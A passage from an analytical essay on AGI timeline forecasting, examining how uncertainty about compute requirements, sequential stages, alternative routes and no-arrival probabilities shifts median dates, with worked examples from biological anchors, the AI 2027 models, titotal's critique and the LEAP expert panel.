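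Newer models keep the second half of the method but no longer use biology to estimate the compute requirement. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" estimates it from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training computation and its performance. Its default inputs give a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for an automated coder, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. Time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

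### Why width doesn't delay the median date

Suppose that affordable effective compute follows a known path that always rises, and that AGI arrives once it reaches the requirement. The chance of AGI by a given date is then the chance that the requirement is no greater than the compute affordable by that date. If there is a 50% chance that three more orders of magnitude will be enough, the median date is when affordable compute has risen by that much. At one order of magnitude a year, that is three years away, whether the forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement spans a factor of ten or a factor of a trillion.

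The same holds for every percentile and for a path of any shape, provided it never falls. It doesn't hold for the mean. If growth slows, each extra order of magnitude takes longer than the last. High requirements then delay the mean date more than low ones bring it forward, so a wider distribution has a later mean date.

Biological anchors comes close to demonstrating that uncertainty spread on both sides of the median barely moves it. Astral Codex Ten reports that deleting every hypothesis except a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The deleted hypotheses have medians spanning 13 orders of magnitude, but they lie on both sides of the middle, so removing them hardly moves the 50% point.

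Cotra's model departs slightly from the simple case because it gives each hypothesis its own rate of algorithmic progress instead of using a single path. She reasoned that if the requirement was already low, there would be less room to reduce it further. This is a small complication compared with two others, which do make width matter.

### Requirements that AI has already passed

A very wide distribution over compute requirements usually puts some probability on amounts that developers have already used. If AGI hasn't arrived, the forecaster has to remove that probability and scale up the rest. Removing only the low end raises the median, and the increase is larger for a wider distribution because more of its probability lies below the cutoff.

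Suppose the requirement, in orders of magnitude beyond today's level, follows a bell curve centred on 3. If the standard deviation is s, the share of the curve below today's level is Φ(−3/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve puts below x. The new median m is the point that splits the remaining probability in half:

Φ((m − 3)/s) = (1 + Φ(−3/s))/2

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Share already ruled out | New median |
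|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 23% | 4.15 |
| 8 | 35% | 6.7 |

With growth of one order of magnitude a year, the forecaster with a standard deviation of 4 now has a median more than a year later than the one with a standard deviation of 1. But the first forecaster also gives a higher chance that less than one more order of magnitude will be enough, 11% against 2%. The first forecaster's median is still later because the two curves cross below 50%, as they did when two forecasters shared an early percentile.

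Cotra made this kind of correction in 2020. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ operations, so she ruled out any requirement below that. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷, by less as the requirement rose. Nobody had yet run training on that scale, but she made the reduction because companies could have afforded much of that range and would probably have paid for it if they had expected a transformative result. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis and under 5% from each of the others, so the overall mixture barely moved.

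The correction should be larger now. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would take effective compute from 10²³ to about 10²⁹, past the median of the lifetime hypothesis. If we treat Cotra's mixture as a bell curve centred on 10³⁵ with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, which is only a rough fit, about 12% of it has now been ruled out. This raises the median remaining growth from 6 orders of magnitude to 6.7, a delay of about eight months at the recent rate. So even for a distribution this wide, ruling out the requirements already passed has a small effect on the median while the middle of the distribution is still far ahead. The effect is much larger for someone who thinks AGI is probably close but has little idea how close.

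### When growth slows

If growth in effective compute slows, a modest disagreement about how much AGI requires can become a large disagreement about when it arrives. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by a third of an order of magnitude a year. Two forecasters have ruled out the requirements that AI has already passed, and both give a 20% chance that AGI needs fewer than two more orders of magnitude. One has a median of 3.5 more orders of magnitude, which effective compute reaches in 3.5 years. The other is less certain and has a median of 5, which it reaches in seven years.

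Both expect a 20% chance of AGI within two years. The first forecaster's median requirement becomes affordable after 3.5 years, before growth slows. The second forecaster's median requirement is 5 orders of magnitude. The first four take four years, but the slowdown makes the fifth take three years instead of one, so the median date is seven years away. For both forecasters, the median date is still when the median requirement becomes affordable.

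The gap depends heavily on when growth changes:

| Growth in effective compute | Median wait, narrower forecaster | Median wait, wider forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude a year throughout | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| Slows to a third after four years | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| Slows to a third after two years | 6.5 years | 11 years |
| Doubles after four years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

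Growth could also accelerate if AI takes over more AI research. In that case, shown in the last row, the two medians would be only a year apart.

The growth figures show no slowdown up to 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports 10.7-fold annual growth, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. The estimate also draws on companies' plans for the next few years, which are weaker evidence than completed training runs. METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests acceleration.

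Some evidence points the other way. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of the improvement came instead from computation used while answering. Earlier trends in this field have also failed to hold. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, but later analyses with more data put the doubling time at about six months.

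Growth in spending will eventually have to slow, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP is a judgement based on past megaprojects, and a company that expected AGI soon might try to exceed it. Even if training computation stopped growing, algorithms improving threefold a year would add almost half an order of magnitude of effective computation annually. That growth would fall to a third of an order of magnitude a year only if algorithmic progress slowed as well. This could happen, since researchers need computation to test new algorithms, but none of this evidence gives a reliable date for a slowdown.

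### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

One published comparison separates uncertainty about the compute requirement from expectations about progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks (XPT) asked superforecasters about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her distribution of requirements unchanged.

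| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, mid-2020s | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run, mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for spending on it to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Resulting chance by 2030** | 8% | 3% |
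| **Resulting chance by 2050** | 46% | 20% |
| **Resulting chance by 2100** | 78% | 60% |
| **Resulting median** | 2050 | About 2090 |

The median moved 40 years later even though the uncertainty about the requirement was the same. The spread of the dates, measured as a ratio, also hardly changed. A lognormal fitted to the 2030 and 2100 probabilities, counting from 2022, has a log spread of about 1.05 with either set of inputs. Slower growth stretched the early and late waits by similar factors. In this test, different expectations about progress account for almost all of the 40-year shift.

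Spending had the largest effect, followed by the price of computation. Over 25 years, Cotra's rates for these two factors would multiply the computation that developers buy by about a million, before her limits apply, while the superforecasters' rates would multiply it by about 540. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, but this made up for only part of the difference. To forecast spending, Cotra estimated what a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards, while many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

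The inputs don't match perfectly. The tournament asked about the retail price of chips, and large companies pay less. Its question about algorithms covered only image classification and went no further than 2030. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question. Hadshar also ran the model with the ends of their ranges, which gave a 7% to 32% chance of transformative AI by 2050, still below Cotra's 46%. The result doesn't represent the superforecasters' overall views on AI, and their direct forecasts for transformative AI were much later still.

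By 2023, the most expensive training run to date had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected for 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Both sides had also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, the superforecasters by more. Part of the 40-year delay therefore came from forecasts of progress that proved too low within a year.

### Objections to forecasting from computation

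Critics have mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that averaging several guesses about a process nobody understands doesn't produce knowledge of it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* develops the point with Fermi estimates, which multiply several guessed numbers to get a rough answer. If five guesses are each off by a factor of about two, their errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this works only when each guess is roughly right. The essay argues that the evolution hypothesis, whose compute estimate comes mostly from counting worms, is a sign that the method had become detached from reality.

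Astral Codex Ten replies that the strange hypotheses at either end cancel out. This is true of the median, which is the same whether evolution requires 10⁴¹ operations or 10⁶⁰. But the median does depend on how much weight the low and high hypotheses get. Cotra set those weights by judgement, and if they are wrong, the median could be wrong too. Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of requirements, and that with low enough requirements even the superforecasters' inputs would allow very early dates.

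How to combine the hypotheses is also disputed. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* raised the standard method for combining several measurements of one quantity, which gives more weight to the more precise measurements and produces a narrower result than any single one. That method suits independent measurements with random errors. Cotra's hypotheses are closer to rival explanations, at most one of which is right, so a mixture that keeps their full width is better.

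Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Alexander answers that no such change had occurred by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, although Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median. The critical essay argues that using extra computation while answering is such a change, since it weakens the link between training computation and ability. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person and so can't replace larger training runs for long.

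Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Cotra's work at Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions the report doesn't make. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues that the method is still useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when AGI arrives, and a better idea could only bring that date forward. On that reading, no one should have treated Cotra's median as a best guess, but she did offer it as a rough estimate for 10 to 50 years ahead, and most people used it that way.

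The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model's complexity hid its dependence on one or two numbers, chiefly the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this was broadly right, though the number that mattered turned out to be the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had identified a related flaw in 2022: the model used a very wide range for the compute requirement but single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Its forecast was therefore overconfident despite that wide range, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

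Adding that missing uncertainty would not necessarily have moved the median. Suppose AGI requires exactly six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute is equally likely to grow by half an order of magnitude, one order or two orders a year. AGI would then take 12, 6 or 3 years to arrive. The median is still six years, as it would be if growth were known to be one order of magnitude a year, but the chance of AGI within three years rises from zero to a third.

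## Several stages, several requirements, several routes

Detailed AGI forecasts usually split the time to AGI into parts, such as a series of milestones or a list of missing abilities, and give each part its own median and spread. Widening every part's spread can move the overall median, even if no part's median changes. The overall median moves later if the parts happen one after another or if AGI needs all of them, and earlier if any one of them would be enough.

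### Stages in sequence

Suppose AGI is seven stages away and each stage has a median length of six months. The medians add up to 42 months. But if the stage lengths are independent and lognormal, the median of the total is about 47 months at σ = 0.5 and 62 months at σ = 1.

The total is longer because a slow stage adds more time than a fast one saves. At σ = 1, a stage has a 10% chance of taking less than 1.7 months, which saves a little over four months, and a 10% chance of taking more than 21.6 months, which adds more than 15. With seven independent stages, there is a 52% chance that at least one is that slow. The other stages cannot save enough time to make up for many delays of that size.

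There is no exact formula for the median of a sum of lognormals. The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation treats the total as a lognormal with the same mean and variance as the sum. At σ = 1, the mean length of a stage is 6 × exp(½), or 9.9 months, so the mean total for seven stages is 69 months. Each stage has a standard deviation of 13 months. Variances add if the stages are independent, so the standard deviation of the total is 13 × √7, or 34 months. A lognormal with that mean and standard deviation has a log spread of 0.47 and a median of 62 months. The approximation gets worse as σ rises well above 1, because rare, very long delays dominate the variance.

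Independence is a strong assumption. If whatever slows one stage also slows the others, the results look quite different (again at σ = 1, in months):

| Correlation between stages | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 62 | 113 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 48 | 144 |
| Perfect | 12 | 42 | 151 |

If the stages are perfectly correlated, the total is seven times the length of one stage, so its median stays at 42 months however wide each stage's distribution is. If the stages are independent, the median is later, but the distribution of the total is much narrower because short and long stages partly offset each other. A forecaster who wrongly treats the stages as independent will therefore put the median too late and give early arrival far too low a probability.

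### Needing everything, or only one thing

Researchers can also work on several missing abilities at once. If AGI needs three of them, it arrives when the last one does. Suppose the three arrival times are independent and each has a median of six years. The chance that all three abilities arrive within six years is then only one in eight. The overall median is the time by which each ability has a 79% chance of having arrived, since 0.79 cubed is about one half. If the logarithm of each arrival time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the 79% point is 0.82 standard deviations above the centre, so the overall median is exp(0.82σ) times the individual one. That gives 9 years at σ = 0.5 and 13.6 years at σ = 1.

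If three jobs must finish before a fourth can start, and the schedule allows each of the three its median time, the fourth will start late seven times out of eight. Project planners call this merge bias. Shortening one of the first three jobs helps only a little, because either of the other two can still cause a delay.

If the three are instead alternative routes to AGI, only the first success matters, so the median is divided by exp(0.82σ) rather than multiplied by it. At σ = 1, three routes with medians of six years give an overall median of 2.6 years. Wider uncertainty makes the median earlier here because each route has a better chance of succeeding very soon, and once one succeeds, it doesn't matter how late the others would have been.

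Both effects grow with the number of parts. At σ = 1, ten independent requirements multiply the median by 4.5, and ten independent routes divide it by 4.5. Correlation between the parts weakens both effects. When it is 0.7, the factor for three parts falls from 2.3 to about 1.6.

A forecast can also combine requirements and routes. If each route has three requirements of its own, uncertainty of σ = 1 multiplies the median by 2.3 when there is one route and by 1.5 when there is a choice of two. With five routes, the two effects almost exactly cancel, so widening the uncertainty barely moves the median.

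### Which structure fits AGI

A strict definition of AGI has several requirements, and AGI arrives only when an AI meets all of them. If it must match people at nearly every cognitive task, its arrival date depends on the last few tasks it masters. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, sets a standard for every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters who use such definitions have a reason to give later medians, and the reason gets stronger the less they know about when each ability will arrive.

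But developers may have several ways to meet those requirements. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post introducing its new model included Daniel Kokotajlo's view of what current AI might lack. He found two limitations especially plausible: AI systems don't keep learning while in use, as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn something. Kokotajlo doubted that AGI has to wait for human researchers to overcome both, in which case its date would depend on the harder one. He thought much larger versions of existing systems might automate AI research anyway, perhaps by pooling what thousands of deployed copies learn, and that the automated researchers could then remove the limitations themselves. So the disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research before it has the missing abilities, which would give developers a second route to them.

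Holden Karnofsky also relies on alternative routes when he reads biological anchors as a soft upper bound, because a better idea could produce AGI before brute-force training does. Cotra's hypotheses were rival estimates of how much compute a single route would need, so she averaged their probabilities instead of taking the date from the lowest estimate.

The case for requirements is strongest within AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that no task in AI research can substitute for another. The model follows Amdahl's law, under which the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast if AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly. Automating 90% of the work therefore gives at most a tenfold speed-up, because people still have to do the other 10%. This constraint is weaker than having to wait for the last requirement,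 since people can move to the remaining tasks and partial automation already helps.

Even with this bottleneck, Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. It would generally move past 2036 only if automation were slow and returns to research diminished steeply. Kwa also notes that developers have already found several things to scale up, including initial training, human feedback, practice at long tasks and computation while answering. One or two more, he says, might be enough to keep progress going. Because these are alternative ways to sustain growth, AGI need not be delayed if one of them runs out.

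Whichever structure is right, its parts probably share many causes. In the AXRP interview, Eli Lifland gave the example of AI fully automating coding within a year. That would suggest that each advance takes less computing power and algorithmic progress than we might have thought, so the remaining stages are likely to be short too. Faster growth in computing power would also help with most requirements and most routes at once. Such strong correlation brings all three structures closer to the case where widening the uncertainty does not move the median.

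### The "benchmarks and gaps" model

One of the two models behind *AI 2027* was a chain of stages called "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland and Jurkovic used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first stage used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which people had spent up to eight hours, and ended when AI scored about as well as the best human could in that time. Lifland's 80% interval for this was September 2025 to January 2031.

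Success on RE-Bench would still leave AI short of doing a programmer's whole job, so Lifland estimated seven further gaps. Each milestone was the previous one plus a new difficulty, which meant the stages had to happen in order. The estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
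| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

The first gap came from a separate simulation of how quickly AI's time horizon would grow, and the other six were lognormal distributions. Some estimates were small because Lifland thought most of the work would already be done. For instance, he expected an AI that can handle huge codebases and month-long projects to have most of the skills it needs to work on several projects at once. Adding up seven gaps as if researchers started each from scratch would have given a much later date.

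The seven medians add up to 42.5 months, almost the same as in the invented example, but most of the gaps are more uncertain, with log spreads between 0.8 and 1.7. The simulation drew them with a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that if one capability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. Treating all seven as lognormals gives a median total of a little over 50 months, about ten months more than the sum of the medians. If the gaps were independent, the median total would be considerably longer.

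The model then converted those months into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development. Lifland expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI had mastered RE-Bench. Once there was a superhuman coder, Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times as fast as in 2024, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40 times. Algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in the model, so overall progress sped up by less.

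At the median inputs, this speed-up roughly halves the time needed to cross the gaps. It shortens long and short crossing times in the same proportion, because the pace depends on what fraction of the total gap AI has crossed, so the forecast stays just as wide in relative terms. The model also assumed that growth in computing power would slow from 2029 and growth in research staff from about 2028, which delays the slow outcomes further without affecting the fast ones.

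### What added uncertainty did to the medians

In May 2025 Lifland revised both *AI 2027* models and measured the effect of each change separately. The other model, "time-horizon extension", skips most of the gaps. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the level a superhuman coder would need. The table gives the change in each median, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
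|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Accelerating growth in time horizons can begin later | +5 | −1 |
| **Uncertainty about software's share of progress** | **+3** | **+2** |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
| **Uncertainty about how fast growth in time horizons accelerates** | **+1** | **+1** |

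Only the two rows in bold add uncertainty, and they moved the medians by one to three months. The new treatment of diminishing returns moved them by 8 and 13 months. The old version assumed that doubling research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely. The new one assumed that each doubling of the total research done so far yields the same amount of progress, so keeping up the pace takes more and more effort.

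Even the small effects of uncertainty may be partly noise. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulations, and Lifland warned that the figures were not precise to within a month or two. The changes add up to 21 months for one model and 13 for the other, but the medians moved by 18 and 15 months.

Small effects are also to be expected because, as with compute requirements, widening a single input around its median doesn't by itself move the median date. An input can move the date by interacting with others, as stages do in a sum, but both models already had many wide inputs, so one more made little difference. The test therefore doesn't show how much all the uncertainty in the models contributed together.

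### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the two models. The *AI 2027* team replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The most disputed point was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. The original models gave this a probability of 40% to 45% and implemented it by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

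If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. titotal objected that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. The curve would reach infinity just as soon if today's AI could do only tasks that take a person a few nanoseconds.

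The assumption also removes most of the effect of a very wide input. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Starting from 15 minutes, and before allowing for AI that speeds up research, the waits are:

| Time horizon required | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
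|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

The interval for the requirement spans more than five years of waiting if doubling times stay constant, but just over one year if growth accelerates. The shape of the growth curve therefore affects both the median and the length of the late tail far more than uncertainty about the requirement does.

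The team answered that the difficulty of the next doubling should depend on what AI can already do. If today's AI were much weaker, its doubling time should be longer, which would shift the whole curve later. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is real. The team gave two arguments that it is. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. The second is that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes help with all long tasks, so going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may take less new learning than going from one minute to two. Neither argument establishes when the acceleration begins. The team conceded that it had not developed the idea enough in April, but it now thought that accelerating growth deserved more weight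 than before.

titotal was clearly right about other things. Projecting the model backwards implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The team traced this to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI making algorithmic progress about three times as fast, when Lifland had intended a factor of 1.9. Fixing this alone moved the time-horizon model's median nine months later.

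The simulation also turned out to use each forecaster's own estimate of when AI would master RE-Bench, rather than using the fitted curve directly. The team defended making such adjustments but agreed that the RE-Bench stage had little point, which they blamed partly on a lack of time. They dropped the stage from the next model.

Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the team's own, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the shift in the median came from fixing errors in how the model calculated progress. Wider input ranges would not have protected against these errors, because every simulation used the same faulty calculation.

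titotal also argued that the models had too many parts for so little data, and showed that several curves could fit the same points and still give very different dates. The team agreed about the curves but not about the complexity. If a model leaves out something important, it said, forecasters will adjust for it by intuition, which is harder for others to check. But a detailed model can also make a forecast look better supported than it is, since most of these inputs were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet.

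### From separate gaps to one simulation

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the list of gaps with one continuous simulation. The AI Futures Project describes it in three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, and then improves itself without needing human researchers. The same equations run throughout, so the stages share many of their inputs. For example, if research yields a lot of progress in a simulation, AI will advance quickly both before and after it automates coding.

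The project also specified correlations between some inputs, such as how quickly AI gets better at coding and at research taste, so early automation of coding tends to go with a fast final stage. AI's improvements to its own research taste would accelerate at least as sharply as in the old model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link between early automation and a fast final stage was right. If automation comes late, developers will have far more computing power by then, and the final stage might be extremely fast. A negative correlation like that would narrow the range of total times and could move the median total later than the sum of the stages' medians.

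With Lifland's inputs, the new model puts a superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon model does. Lifland explained the difference by comparing single runs with every input at its median, so the explanation doesn't involve the width of the uncertainty. About two years came from a smaller AI speed-up before AI fully automates coding. New input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computation that experiments need each added about a year.

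The same comparison roughly measures the combined effect of all the uncertainty in the new model. With every input at its median, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The median of the full set of simulations is about five years after August 2027, or around August 2032. This suggests that the uncertainty adds about eight months to a six-year wait, although "five years" is rounded and the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to over a year. The effect is modest for a model with such wide inputs, and much smaller than in the example with seven independent stages.

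According to METR, changing only the input that controls how quickly time-horizon growth accelerates could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The old models split the probability among three cases, with Lifland's version giving 45% to accelerating growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slowing growth. Lifland told AXRP that the new inputs put 90% on accelerating growth, but with a wide range for how strong the acceleration is. At the weak end, each doubling might be only 1% easier than the last, which in practice is hard to tell from exponential growth.

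By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was relying less on that input. Its preferred method started from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for full automation of coding. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the required uplift were 10 or 40 instead, the wait would be 16 or 26 months. People disagree much less about the required uplift than about whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of a month or a millennium.

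The project took a weighted average of the distributions from this method and two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. This treats the methods as alternative estimates of the same date, so the combined median falls between the lowest and highest of their three medians. Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same answer and narrowed the forecast slightly. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs. The project acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views.

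Brendan Halstead used both a requirement and an alternative route to adjust the results for the time between full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months for this period, in case it includes unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. The model had recently left out one such step, the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms. Halstead also set a maximum for the period in each simulation, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because AI might speed up chip design and production and so offer a way past slow progress in software.

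## Allowing for no arrival, outside delays and disagreement within a panel

A forecast can be a weighted average of several curves. Someone who thinks AGI might never arrive is averaging an ordinary curve with one that stays at zero. Someone who thinks a war might delay AGI is averaging a peacetime curve with a wartime one. An organisation that combines a panel's answers may average all its members' curves. The average is usually wider than a typical curve in it, but its median may be later or earlier, depending on the curves' positions and weights.

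### A chance that AGI doesn't arrive

Surveys often ask whether AGI will arrive within some period and then, assuming it does, when. The answer to the second question is a conditional forecast. Let F(t) be the conditional chance of arrival by date t, and let q be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive within the period. The overall chance of arrival by date t is then (1 − q) × F(t). At the overall median this equals one half, so:

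F(median) = 0.5/(1 − q)

The overall median is at the 50/(1 − q)th percentile of the conditional forecast, which is the 62.5th percentile if q is 20%. If q is above 50%, the overall forecast has no median within the period.

How much later this makes the median depends on the width of the conditional forecast. For a lognormal, the table shows the factor by which the median wait grows:

| Chance of no arrival | Conditional percentile | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
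|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 1.62 | 2.63 | 4.27 |

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive therefore moves the median more for someone who is also very unsure when. Small doubts move it little in either case. In the biological anchors forecast, Cotra put 10% on none of the hypotheses being right and treated that case as no transformative AI this century. Without that 10%, the median would be the date when the published curve reaches 45%, just before 2050. Including it moved the median only two or three years later, to 2052.

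Allowing for no arrival also lowers the near-term probability, because it multiplies every point on the curve by 1 − q. The wide forecaster from the opening example gives a 10% chance of AGI within two years and a median of 7.2 years. If this forecaster adds a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and leaves the conditional curve unchanged, the chance within two years falls to 8% and the median moves to 9.9 years. To keep the 10%, the forecaster must make the conditional curve steeper at the start, which gives an overall median of 8.7 years with the same σ.

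### The LEAP panel's overall median

The Forecasting Research Institute calls its panel of specialists and superforecasters the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel answered a two-part question about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert's quartiles are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

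| | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Chance by 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Median | 2050 | 2056–57 |

The overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065). Linear interpolation puts it in 2057, and a lognormal curve puts it in 2056. So the widely quoted 2050 is six or seven years earlier than the date by which these experts give AGI an even chance of arriving.

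The date for a 25% chance moves less, from 2039 to about 2041. The date for a 75% chance moves much more, to the 93.75th percentile of the conditional forecast. That percentile must lie between 2065 and 2100, but the published quartiles don't show where.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. The institute's summary doesn't give their quartiles, so estimating their overall median requires a guess about how wide their forecast is. If the late half of their forecast has the same proportions as the experts', their overall median is around 2053.

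These calculations combine the median answer to one question with the median answers to another, and the middle expert may differ between questions. If the experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also expect it latest, the order of the experts is similar on both questions and the result is about right. Otherwise, the institute would need to work out each expert's overall median and then take the middle one.

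### What the panel was predicting

Forecasters had to estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. This meant predicting the opinions of a few hundred specialists as well as the technology.

The panel may not agree that AGI has arrived until some time after it has. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a cautious panellist might wait for evidence about hundreds of jobs. Like any added stage, this delay makes the median later. Impressive performance in the occupations its members know best could also persuade the panel too early.

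Two details of the definition also affect comparisons with insiders. The system must be commercially available, so one that a company uses only internally wouldn't count, even though insiders may well have such systems in mind. It must also beat the professionals of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as AI helps people do better work.

The remaining 20% includes the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also that it arrives after 2100, or arrives earlier without convincing most of the panel. The 20% is therefore not the experts' probability that AGI will never exist. How it divides among these outcomes doesn't affect the median, because they all lie beyond it.

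LEAP has had trouble before with a question about its own members' opinions. Its first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. Experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% but see almost no chance of it being the most popular choice. The team corrected its wording. The 2026 question asks for the probability of a majority, so its answers can go into the formula.

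### Delays from outside the model

A model of AI progress usually leaves out wars, recessions and new laws. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in April 2025 that there would be no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. They then gave "all-things-considered" forecasts, which allowed for influences outside their models such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table shows medians and 80% intervals for the arrival of a superhuman coder:

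| | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
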